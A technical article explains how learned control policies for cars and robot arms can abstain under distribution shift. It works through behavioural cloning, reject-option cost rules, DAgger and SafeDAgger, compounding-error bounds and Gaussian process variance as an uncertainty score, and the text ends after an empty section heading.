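# Uncertainty-based abstention for learned control policies under distribution shift

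## Learned control policies and the option not to act

A control policy is a function that maps what a robot or vehicle senses at one moment (an observation) to what it does next (an action). Engineers can write this function by hand or fit it to data, in which case it is called a learned policy. A learned policy returns an action for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the action itself doesn't show whether the training data supports it. Uncertainty-based abstention methods compute a number at each step that should be high when that support is lacking, and when the number is high they make the machine slow down, stop or hand control to someone else. Researchers have tried these methods on small networks that only steer and on vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

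### A small car that steers from camera images

A simple example is a small car with cameras on the front and a policy that controls only how far the wheels turn. By 2004, DAVE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, had trained a radio-controlled car of this kind on hours of human driving and sent it through a junk-filled alley similar to the places where the training data was collected. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that the car crashed about every 20 metres in complex environments.

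To train a car like this, a person drives it by remote control while a computer stores each image with the steering command the person gave at that moment. Training then adjusts a neural network until its command for each stored image is close to the person's. Learning a task from demonstrations is called imitation learning, and this supervised copying is its simplest form, behavioural cloning. The expert is the person, or sometimes another controller, whose actions the policy imitates and who may take over from the policy.

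Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the method to a full-size car with DAVE-2, a system trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving. Training minimised the mean squared error, the average of (π(o) − a)² over the recorded images, where o is the image, π(o) is the network's command and a is the driver's. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

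That formula has no term for crashes. Training fits the network's output to the driver's command on the images in the data set, but does not directly constrain its output on images unlike them. The network's behaviour on a given input therefore depends heavily on data coverage, meaning how densely the training data surround that input. Coverage for DAVE-2 was uneven by design because the team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022) similarly reports that behavioural cloning has worked well for lane following, but that dense traffic remains hard and there are no guarantees for rare situations.

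### Distribution shift and covariate shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, attributes the problem to an assumption behind most machine learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution. This assumption routinely fails for robots, many of which learn in a simulator and then work in the real world. *AutoDRIVE* (2022) describes this step for a camera-steered vehicle, where the same network that drove the simulated vehicle was then deployed on the physical one.

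Covariate shift is distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same. If the small car was trained at noon and drives at dusk, its images are darker, but a left bend still requires left steering. If someone instead replaces the steering motor with one that turns the wheels half as far for the same command, every familiar image needs a different command. This is distribution shift without covariate shift, and a score that measures how unusual the image looks won't detect the change, at least until the car drifts into an unusual position.

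The car's own driving can also cause covariate shift. Bojarski and colleagues report that data from human driving alone are not enough, because the car slowly drifts off the road. Competent drivers rarely head for the verge, so the data contain few images of this, and small errors compound. They added shifted and rotated views to the data, with steering labels that would bring the car back within two seconds.

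### A road never seen, and a fork

The machine-learning literature distinguishes between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. In machine learning, the term usually refers to uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce (*Machine Learning*, 2025). Aleatoric uncertainty is variation inherent in the data, and more data does not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements.

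If the small car was trained only on tarmac, many different networks would fit its training data equally well but steer differently on gravel. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few recorded laps on gravel would reduce it.

The expert drove through a fork in the road many times, turning left half the time and right half the time. If the left command is −0.5 and the right command is +0.5, the single number that minimises the squared error is their average, 0, which sends the car straight into whatever stands between the two branches. More data makes the estimate of this average more precise, but the variance of the expert's commands around it stays at 0.25.

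*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) makes the same point about intersections, where the image alone cannot determine whether to turn or go straight, so the mapping from image to control command is no longer a function. It therefore gives the network a navigation command as a second input. Supplying "turn left" removes most of the uncertainty that seemed irreducible from the image alone, so uncertainty is "aleatoric" only relative to a choice of inputs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) states more generally that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

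When the policy abstains, the two cases need different remedies. On the gravel track, the expert's help is useful and worth recording. Another demonstration adds nothing at the fork, where the car needs either an instruction or a policy that can represent two good options and commit to one of them.

### Score, gate and fallback

An abstaining policy has three parts besides the learned policy π: an uncertainty score, a gate and a fallback. The uncertainty score s(o) is a number computed at each step, for example the distance between the current image and the most similar training image. The gate compares the score with a threshold τ. If s(o) ≤ τ, the car executes π(o). Otherwise, the gate blocks the policy and the car uses the fallback, such as slowing down, stopping, or handing control to a simpler controller or the expert.

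A designer can change the score, the gate or the fallback without changing the other two, and each fails differently. With a poor score, the car doesn't detect the gravel track. With a badly set gate, it stops at every shadow or never stops at all. The fallback can be unsuitable even when the score and gate both work, for example if the car correctly detects gravel and then brakes hard on it.

The source of the score limits what it can detect. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and output. Ambiguity in this sense includes the fork, but also cases where the chosen type of model is too simple for the task, so it is not the same as aleatoric uncertainty. A rejector that uses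 only the input is typically suited to novelty rejection. Confidence derived from an ordinary predictor's output is typically suited to ambiguity rejection, because such a predictor captures how outputs depend on inputs but not how common the inputs are. A spread in the predicted commands of the small car's network might therefore flag the fork but miss the gravel track.

A gate makes the policy act less. The acting rate is the share of steps or episodes in which the policy may act (work on selective prediction calls it "coverage"). A car that never moves never crashes, so a crash rate is hard to interpret without the acting rate. Bojarski and colleagues used a related measure in simulation, counting each human intervention as six seconds without autonomy. Ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy.

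### The cost rule

The gate should block the policy when the expected loss from acting exceeds the loss from using the fallback. The expected loss from acting is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all bad outcomes.

Suppose a crash has a loss of 100, a stop has a loss of 2, and an uneventful drive has a loss of 0, in whatever unit the operator likes. If the crash probability is p, acting has an expected loss of 100p, so abstaining is better when 100p > 2, or when p is above 2%. At a crash probability of 1%, the car should drive on and accept an expected loss of 1. At 10%, it should stop, because driving on would have an expected loss of 10. The threshold is the loss from a stop divided by the loss from a crash, so if the loss from a stop were five times as large, the car should tolerate a crash probability of up to 10%.

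Paudel describes a 2018 system by Gurău and colleagues that applied roughly this rule to a vehicle. It recorded how well the vehicle detected pedestrians at each location. On later visits, the system granted or withheld autonomy by weighing the penalties its designers had assigned to each combination of situation and decision. Paudel cautions that the method depends on a human to intervene, which is not possible in many applications.

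The rule requires an expected loss, which an uncertainty score does not provide. For example, a distance of 14 between two images does not convert into a crash probability. But a gate can still use the score if it ranks inputs in the same order as their expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) calls such a score "proper". A suitable threshold on a proper score reproduces the rule's decisions, except for ties. If the order is wrong, no threshold does, and the car stops for unfamiliar scenes that are harmless and keeps driving in dangerous ones that look familiar.

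### Chow's reject option, and what changes in control

Researchers in pattern recognition developed this rule long before roboticists used it. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in character recognition. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. In the notation of *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the classifier rejects when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − c. Dividing the small car's numbers by 100 gives these costs with c = 0.02, and the classifier then answers only when it is more than 98% sure.

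Choosing a value for c is often hard, for instance when errors cause injuries and rejections take minutes. Franc and colleagues examine two formulations that don't require it. One fixes the highest tolerable error rate among accepted cases and maximises the acting rate; the other fixes a minimum acting rate and minimises the error. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost-based version, a threshold on the expected loss of each input. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) explains that a limit on the abstention rate is the natural choice when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected inputs. One remote operator in charge of fifty small cars would face this bottleneck.

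All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. A learned policy has only estimates, and they are least reliable on unfamiliar roads.

Abstaining is harder in control because the situation can change before a person takes over. A character reader can leave a smudged letter for a clerk and the letter will stay the same, but a car keeps moving. The six seconds that Bojarski and colleagues counted for each intervention covered retaking control, re-centring the car and restarting the self-steering. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 83 metres in that time.

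The 2% rule also depends on the period over which the crash probability is measured. DAVE-2 ran at 30 frames per second. Suppose that on a bad stretch of road each decision carries a 0.1% crash probability, independently of the others. A gate that applied the 2% rule to single decisions would always let the policy act. Over 100 decisions, a little more than three seconds, the crash probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The expected loss is then 9.5, compared with 2 for a stop that would have avoided the stretch. The gate must therefore compare the expected loss over time if the policy acts now with the expected loss over time if the fallback does.

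Unlike a classifier's refusal, a control policy's refusal affects its next input. If a car stops in front of an object it has never encountered, the next image shows the same object, so the uncertainty score stays high and the gate keeps the car stopped. A stop that was expected to be brief, with a penalty of 2, then blocks the lane until somebody comes.

The fallback itself can also cause harm. On a fast road with traffic behind, a sudden stop might carry a 5% chance of a rear-end collision. The expected cost of stopping is then 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7, so the car should keep driving at any crash probability below 7%. The classification framework can account for this harm, because *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* lets the cost of rejection depend on the input. It does not account for how a rejection affects later inputs.

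### An agent that asked for demonstrations

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built an early and unusually complete version of the scheme. They list earlier robots that requested demonstrations, from 1999 onwards, and a 1996 framework in which a learning agent asked other agents for advice when all its options looked about equally good. Before each action, Chernova and Veloso's agent checks the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated state and the classifier's confidence in the action it has picked. The distance threshold is three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. If either check fails, the agent pauses and requests a demonstration, which then joins the training data.

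The distance check detects unfamiliar states, and the confidence check detects ambiguous ones. Chernova and Veloso give a reason to keep them separate. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, where they have no data, so only the distance check detects the problem.

The two researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated highway, where a car at a fixed speed had to weave between slower ones by staying in its lane or moving one lane left or right. When the teacher alone chose what to demonstrate, training took 1,300 demonstrations, and the final policy spent 2.7% of its time in contact with another car. When the agent chose, using thresholds fitted to the data, training took 504 demonstrations, and the contact time was 1.9%. The comparison used only one simulator and one teacher, who was one of the researchers.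 The simulator also froze during every request, in line with their stated assumption that the agent can pause, so the experiment did not test the difficulties of requesting help while the car is moving.

The 1.9% collision rate remained after the agent had stopped requesting demonstrations. These collisions happened in states where it was confident and wrong, mostly when it merged too close to another vehicle. To remove them, the teacher had to watch and correct mistakes after the fact. Corrections alone brought the final collision rate to zero with 547 demonstrations, but the agent had 278 collisions during training. Requests and corrections together also brought the rate to zero, with 703 demonstrations and 188 training collisions. In this experiment, the gate prevented many errors while the policy was still learning, but it did not prevent errors the agent made confidently.

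## How errors compound in imitation learning

Most of the last collisions in Chernova and Veloso's simulator came from single bad decisions. A cloned policy can also fail when small errors compound, as in the drift that Bojarski and colleagues corrected for. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert it imitates. This bound grows with the square of the task's length.

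### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task lasts T steps (T is called the horizon) and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. For the small car, a step might cost 1 whenever the car is off the road. A departure is a step at which the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert. Let ε be the probability of a departure, averaged over the states the expert visits. The proof of the bound has four parts.

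1. Until its first departure, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it has paid the same cost.
2. The error probabilities of the T steps add up to Tε. The probability that the policy has departed by any given step is therefore at most Tε.
3. After a departure, the car may be in a state unlike anything in the training data, and nothing limits its error rate there. In the worst case, it pays 1 at every remaining step.
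4. The expected extra cost at any one step is therefore at most Tε, and the total over T steps is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

If J(π) is the expected total cost of the policy and J(π*) that of the expert, the result is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

If a policy has an error rate of 0.001 on a 200-step task, it agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. The chance that it departs from the expert during the run is at most 0.2, and the extra cost is at most 0.2 × 200 = 40 units. For a 400-step task, the bound on the extra cost is 160 units.

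The bound describes a worst case. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and the policy never recovers from one, the expected extra cost is about 19. It reaches 40 if all the errors fall on the first step, because a policy that errs there in 20% of runs, and nowhere else, also has an average error rate of 0.001. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points to an example in the 2010 paper where the cost grows as T²ε, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

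### DAgger and the linear bound

Step 3 makes the bound quadratic because the expert's demonstrations rarely show what to do after a departure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The learner first trains on a recording of the expert driving. The learned policy then drives, and the expert gives the correct action for each state the policy visits. The learner retrains on these labelled states and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

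A different argument applies to a policy that has a low error rate ε on the states it visits itself. It compares a run in which the policy drives for t steps before the expert takes over with one in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The only difference is who chooses the action at step t. If both would choose the same action, the costs are equal; if not, suppose the policy's choice adds at most u to the total cost. Extending the policy's turn one step at a time, from no steps to all T, gives T such comparisons. The cost differences sum to at most uTε, so J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε. With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.2.

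The fall from 40 to 0.2 depends on two conditions. The error rate of 0.001 must hold on the states the policy itself visits, where a cloned policy may make far more errors than on the expert's states. The expert must also be able to recover quickly from a single wrong action. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as 200, and the bound is 40 again. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would normally have visited.

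DAgger's guarantee also requires that some policy available to the learner do well on all the collected states together, and that the loss be strongly convex, which it generally isn't for deep networks. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to imitate it from shrunken game images. A controller trained only on these demonstrations did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With one lap of training data per round, DAgger's controller almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

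DAgger is hazardous because it lets a barely trained policy drive. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the first few policies may make many more mistakes. In the game, a kart that fell simply reappeared in the middle of the track, but a real car could be wrecked. Labelling is also hard for people. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a human cannot drive well without feedback, and during DAgger's rounds the car mostly does not respond to the human's steering. This makes the labels worse, and the constant work tires the person out.

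### An illustration: the same bound with a gate

A gate can limit the cost of a departure by ending it early. The following calculation is an illustration and not a published theorem. It keeps the cloned policy from before, with T = 200 and ε = 0.001, so the policy departs from familiar states at most 0.2 times per run on average. Suppose the gate catches 90% of departures, and each caught departure costs 5 steps while the fallback brings the car back. A missed departure may cost all 200 steps. The bound becomes

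0.001 × 200 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.9,

compared with 40 without the gate. Missed departures account for 4.0 of the 4.9 units. Catching 99% of departures would therefore lower the bound to about 1.4, while halving the recovery time would lower it only to 4.45. The bound also still has a quadratic part, because each missed departure can cost the rest of the run. For 400 steps, it is 17.8.

The calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the score rises as soon as the policy leaves familiar states. If it rises 20 steps late, each caught departure adds 25 failed steps and the bound is 8.5. The second is that the fallback returns the car to familiar states. A car that stops on the verge may be safe, but it has not returned to those states. If every remaining step then counts as a failure, a caught departure adds as many failed steps as a missed one, and the bound is 40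 again.

Other premises are easier to overlook:

- After each return, the policy's error rate is 0.001 again, as it was on the expert's states.
- The gate catches 90% of departures in the conditions of use, and not only in the designer's tests.
- The first wrong action is not itself the accident. A gate that looks only at observations can respond to an error only after the error has changed what the car sees.
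- False alarms cost nothing. If the gate also interrupted the policy at 1% of familiar steps, at 5 units each time, this would add about 10 units per run, twice the bound itself.

### SafeDAgger: a gate inside the training loop

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger adds a gate to DAgger that gives the expert control when the learner probably shouldn't drive. The gate uses a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the learned policy would disagree with the expert about how to act on the current image.

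To train the safety policy, Zhang and Cho record the expert's steering on a separate set of images and compare it with the learned policy's steering on the same images. They label an image unsafe if the squared difference exceeds 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and safe otherwise. At this threshold, roughly a fifth of the initial training images were unsafe. The safety policy learns to predict these labels from image features inside the learned policy's network, so it doesn't require the expert's input before each decision.

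While the car collects new data, the safety policy checks every frame. If it predicts that the learned policy will agree with the expert, the learned policy drives. Otherwise, the expert drives. Only the frames it flags as unsafe are labeled by the expert and added to the training data. The learned policy and the safety policy are then retrained.

Zhang and Cho tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a program that read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, while the learned policy had only a camera image. Before any SafeDAgger rounds, the cloned policy and the gate together drove the test tracks perfectly, with the expert in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds, the learned policy also drove perfectly without the gate. DAgger improved more slowly, although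 its policy trained on the same number of new images.

SafeDAgger also needed fewer labels. It collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images in the three rounds, while DAgger queried the expert on up to 390,000 images per round before sampling them down to the same numbers. The conference version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, reports that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries.

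The results show that a gate can work when an excellent driver is available at every frame. They don't show how much the timing of the handovers mattered, because the gate wasn't compared with one that handed over equally often at random. The program also took over instantly, which a person could not do. In one additional run, the safety policy predicted disagreement one second ahead, and Zhang and Cho report a similar trend. This would give a human a little warning.

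It is also unclear how well the safety policy would recognise unfamiliar states. Its first training data came only from the expert's driving, so its predictions elsewhere are extrapolations, like those of the policy it monitors. Zhang and Cho expect it to be more robust because it has separate training data and a simpler distinction to learn. In their sample images, it mostly seemed to react to other cars and the start of sharp curves. These are difficult parts of ordinary driving, and a network can learn to flag them without learning to detect an unfamiliar road. EnsembleDAgger, a later variant, also uses disagreement among several trained models.

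### Abstaining during training and in use

Each handover during training gives the learner an expert action as a training label, so a similar state is less likely to trigger the gate in the next round. Even a false alarm adds some data. In the TORCS experiment, the share of time the expert had to drive fell from round to round.

Once deployed, the policy often stays fixed. If it hands control to the expert at a certain bend today, it will do so again tomorrow. With an expert share of 7.11%, the expert then drives for a little over four minutes of every hour for as long as the car is in service.

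A handover during deployment may also produce no training label. If the fallback is to stop the car, nobody demonstrates what it should have done. If the fallback is a simpler controller, its action may be safe but not worth copying. A human who takes over provides a correction, but it improves the policy only if someone records it and retrains the network. The proofs about learners that ask for help mostly cover learners that receive an answer, so they do not automatically apply to a car that only stops.

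*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies abstention without such answers. It extends earlier work on single predictions, in which the learner has labelled examples from the training conditions but only unlabelled ones from the new conditions. In the extension, the learner can abstain partway through a run when the dynamics have changed, meaning that the same action now has a different effect.

### A strict gate and the states it hides

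A gate that is strict enough for deployment can be too strict for collecting training data. Suppose the expert takes over whenever a small car is 10 cm from the centre of its lane. The data will contain many corrections at 10 cm and none at 50 cm. This does no harm as long as the gate catches every departure. But if it misses one, or if someone later relaxes the threshold, the car can reach 50 cm, where the policy has no examples of how to get back. If the gate is so strict that the expert always drives, the result is ordinary behavioural cloning.

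Ross and colleagues also tested imitation learning in a second game, Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations did not show how to escape from right beside one. DAgger's policies learned to escape because they got stuck during training and the expert labeled those states with the actions to take.

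They then varied how often the expert, rather than the learner, chose the action during data collection. When the expert acted only in the first round, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300 for a full stage. Halving the expert's share of actions each round raised the average to 3,030. Reducing it by only a tenth each round made learning much slower, and performance had not levelled off after 20 rounds. A little expert control may have helped by getting Mario unstuck, which let him collect more varied data, although the gain was small.

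Even a small share of expert control changes the data DAgger collects. If the expert chooses each action with probability β, the learner controls an entire run of T steps with probability (1 − β)ᵀ. For T = 200, this probability is less than one in a billion when β = 0.1 and only 37% when β = 0.005. DAgger's guarantee therefore requires the expert's average share of control to approach zero over the rounds. A gate intervenes at selected moments rather than at random, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but its data also come from a mixture of expert and learner control.

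Zhang and Cho note that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if the designer gradually raises τ, the disagreement the gate tolerates. When τ exceeds every disagreement, the learner always drives and SafeDAgger becomes DAgger. But raising τ also lets the learner drive when it disagrees more with the expert, which is the danger the gate was meant to prevent. In their experiment, a fixed τ was enough, because the expert's share of the driving fell as the policy improved.

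### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

The bound T²ε takes the error rate ε as given. Recent theory is more optimistic about how low the error rate will be after a certain number of demonstrations. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Their bound on the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations and does not depend on T. The extra cost is at most T times this probability, so it grows at most linearly with T. For example, if 1% of 200-step runs contain a departure, the extra cost is at most 2.

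This result requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on the result for every class of policies. Errors can again grow quadratically if the learner fits a separate policy for each time step, or if the expert's actions vary, as they did at the fork in the road.

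In practice, the learner often cannot represent the expert's policy. Zhang and Cho's expert, for instance, had the distance to each car ahead, which the learned policy could only estimate from an image. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners with less information than their expert and found that the error of behavior cloning depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger's error less so. Its results suggest that this mismatch may be a more basic cause of compounding than a shortage of demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a condition under which some algorithms can avoid quadratic growth in error even when the learner cannot match the expert.

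The case for asking the expert also depends on whether one counts demonstrations or labelled states. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, but a gated learner asks about individual states. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) prove that a variant of DAgger has a better guarantee per labelled state than cloning if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss and an interactive label takes little more effort than an ordinary one. They tested the variant on four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

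For continuous commands such as steering, errors can grow even faster than the quadratic bound suggests. A cloned steering command almost never equals the expert's exactly, so ε is close to 1 and T²ε gives no useful limit. The analysis has to use the size of the error instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert is smooth and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. In the paper's construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems that need different corrections, and a policy that copies the expert well destabilises one of them.

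Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this. Simple cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. Their simulations also show benefits from diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise, and from action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions and executes them before observing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as fast as 2ᵀ and that predicting the expert's actions from past states reduces this growth. Acting on delayed observations has the same benefit.

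Exponential growth would leave a gate very little time to act. If a 1 cm deviation doubled at every step, it would reach 1.28 metres after seven steps, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. This is a worst case, but *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) followed the effect of an action error from individual states and found that growth was common among the states with a clear result. States in which the error clearly died out were uncommon. The paper recommends training policies explicitly on deviations they must recover from, because standard imitation learning does not reliably teach recovery.

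## Gaussian process variance

A gate can limit compounding errors only if its score rises soon after the policy leaves familiar states. For inputs with a few dimensions, the variance from Gaussian process regression can serve as this score. The method fits a function to data and returns a predicted action and a variance for each input. With the usual settings, the variance grows with distance from the training data. Roboticists mainly use the method to teach robot arms a movement from a few demonstrations, with the position of the robot's hand as the input instead of a camera image.

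### A distribution over functions

Suppose the small car's only input is a number x, its distance from the centre of the lane in units of 10 cm. A policy is then a curve that gives a steering command for each x. Before any demonstration, many smooth curves are possible, and a Gaussian process assigns probabilities to them. *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Arduengo, Colomé and colleagues, 2020) describes this informally as a distribution over functions. Formally, the command at each x is a random variable, and the commands at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

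When the expert demonstrates a command at x = 0, curves that pass far from that command become improbable. The curves that are still probable pass close together at x = 0 and spread out on either side. At each x, their average is the predicted command and their variance is the uncertainty score.

How fast the curves spread depends on the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the commands at two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

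k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls, and it is about 0.61 when the inputs are a distance ℓ apart.

### The mean and the variance

After n demonstrated inputs, the mean and variance at a new input x are

μ(x) = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The terms have the following meanings:

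- y lists the n demonstrated actions.
- k* lists the kernel values between the new input and each demonstrated input.
- K is the n × n table of kernel values between the demonstrated inputs themselves.
- σ² is the noise variance, which describes how far a demonstrated action typically lies from the underlying curve. Multiplying it by the identity matrix I adds it to the diagonal of K.
- k(x, x) is the prior variance, the variance at x before any demonstration.

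The mean is a weighted sum of the demonstrated actions. The variance starts at its prior value and falls by the amount the demonstrations reveal about the action at x. The inverse matrix keeps near-duplicate demonstrations from counting as separate evidence. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero, so without nearby data the predicted action is zero.

### One demonstration, worked by hand

With one demonstration at 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, every matrix is a single number. The variance is

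v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²) / 1.01.

For ℓ = 1 and x = 1, the exponential is 0.368. Dividing by 1.01 gives 0.364, so the variance is about 0.64.

| Distance from the demonstration | Variance, ℓ = 1 | Variance, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

A second demonstration lowers the variance more when it adds new information than when it repeats the first. With ℓ = 1 and one demonstration at x = 0, the variance at x = 1 is 0.636. Repeating that demonstration lowers it only to 0.634, while adding one at x = 2 instead lowers it to 0.36.

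The mean also changes with distance. With ℓ = 1, if the expert steered 0.4 at x = 0, the predicted command is 0.24 at x = 1 and 0.05 at x = 2. It approaches the prior mean of zero, which for this car means driving straight ahead. The prior mean therefore acts as a default action, which may or may not be sensible.

An arm whose action is a velocity stands still by default. In *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation*, Winter, Klüpfel and colleagues ran a plain Gaussian process policy 40 times on a real arm. It collided 23 times and ran out of time 17 times. A diffusion policy with default settings collided 39 times and ran out of time once. The default can be worse for a gripper. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*, Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2022) point out that a zero angle and a fully open gripper could tilt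 or drop the object. For these two outputs, they evaluate the Gaussian process at the most similar demonstrated position instead of the current one.

### How the kernel defines familiarity

A variance threshold is meaningful only together with a length scale ℓ. Suppose the gate blocks the policy when the variance exceeds 0.5. With the same demonstration, the car stops beyond a distance of 0.83 if ℓ = 1 and beyond 2.48 if ℓ = 3. At a distance of 2, it therefore stops in the first case and drives on in the second.

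Designers often choose the length scale and the other settings, known as hyperparameters, by maximising the log marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the demonstrated actions are under the model:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises settings that make the demonstrated actions improbable, and the second penalises those flexible enough to fit almost anything. Arduengo and colleagues warn that the optimisation can have several local optima.

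This criterion depends on how the actions vary between demonstrated inputs, not on how far from those inputs the policy remains safe. If the driver hardly steers on a wide, straight road, a long length scale can fit the data well. The variance then stays low far to either side of the demonstrated path, even if there is a ditch there.

Winter and colleagues tune the hyperparameters on simulated runs instead. Their search penalises failure to reach the goal, slow runs and distance from the demonstrations. Some inputs describe the task rather than the arm, such as the forces on the gripper's fingers or a number that identifies the object. They used a length scale of about 8 for the forces, and the arm still succeeded every time with errors of up to 2.5 newtons added to the readings. They used a length scale of 0.095 for three objects numbered 2, 5 and 9. At that setting the kernel between two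 different objects is practically zero, so demonstrations with a mustard bottle do not lower the variance for a cracker box.

They also describe a trade-off in choosing the length scale. A short length scale restricts the learned policy to a narrow region around the demonstrations, which suppresses places where the arm would wrongly come to rest. A long one lets the arm recover from further away, but the policy then controls a wider region that includes some of those places.

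### Contradictory demonstrations

The demonstrated actions y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. With fixed hyperparameters, the variance therefore depends only on where the demonstrations are, not on what the expert did there.

Suppose the expert at the fork in the road steers −0.5 once and +0.5 once from the same input. The mean is 0, which sends the car between the branches. The variance is 1 − 2/2.01, or about 0.005, half of what it was after one demonstration. Two identical commands would give the same variance. A gate that uses this variance lets the car drive into the obstacle, and the action appears better supported than it did with one demonstration.

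Refitting the hyperparameters helps only partly. Refitting the noise variance to these two demonstrations, with everything else fixed, raises it from 0.01 to about 0.43 and raises the variance at the fork to about 0.18. But a standard Gaussian process uses one noise level for all inputs, so the variance also rises on every straight stretch where the expert was consistent.

The same property can be useful. Mészáros and colleagues let a person use a gamepad to correct a robot arm while it moves. The corrections change the actions stored with the demonstrated positions but add no new positions, so the person can make the movement much faster without changing which positions count as familiar.

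Franzese, Mészáros and colleagues (2021) combine both kinds of update in *ILoSA*. If the variance at the current position exceeds a threshold, their system stores the correction as a new data point. Otherwise it changes the existing actions nearby. They note that simply adding contradictory data biases the prediction towards the more frequent examples, so a person's correction may have no visible effect.

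### Variability and missing data

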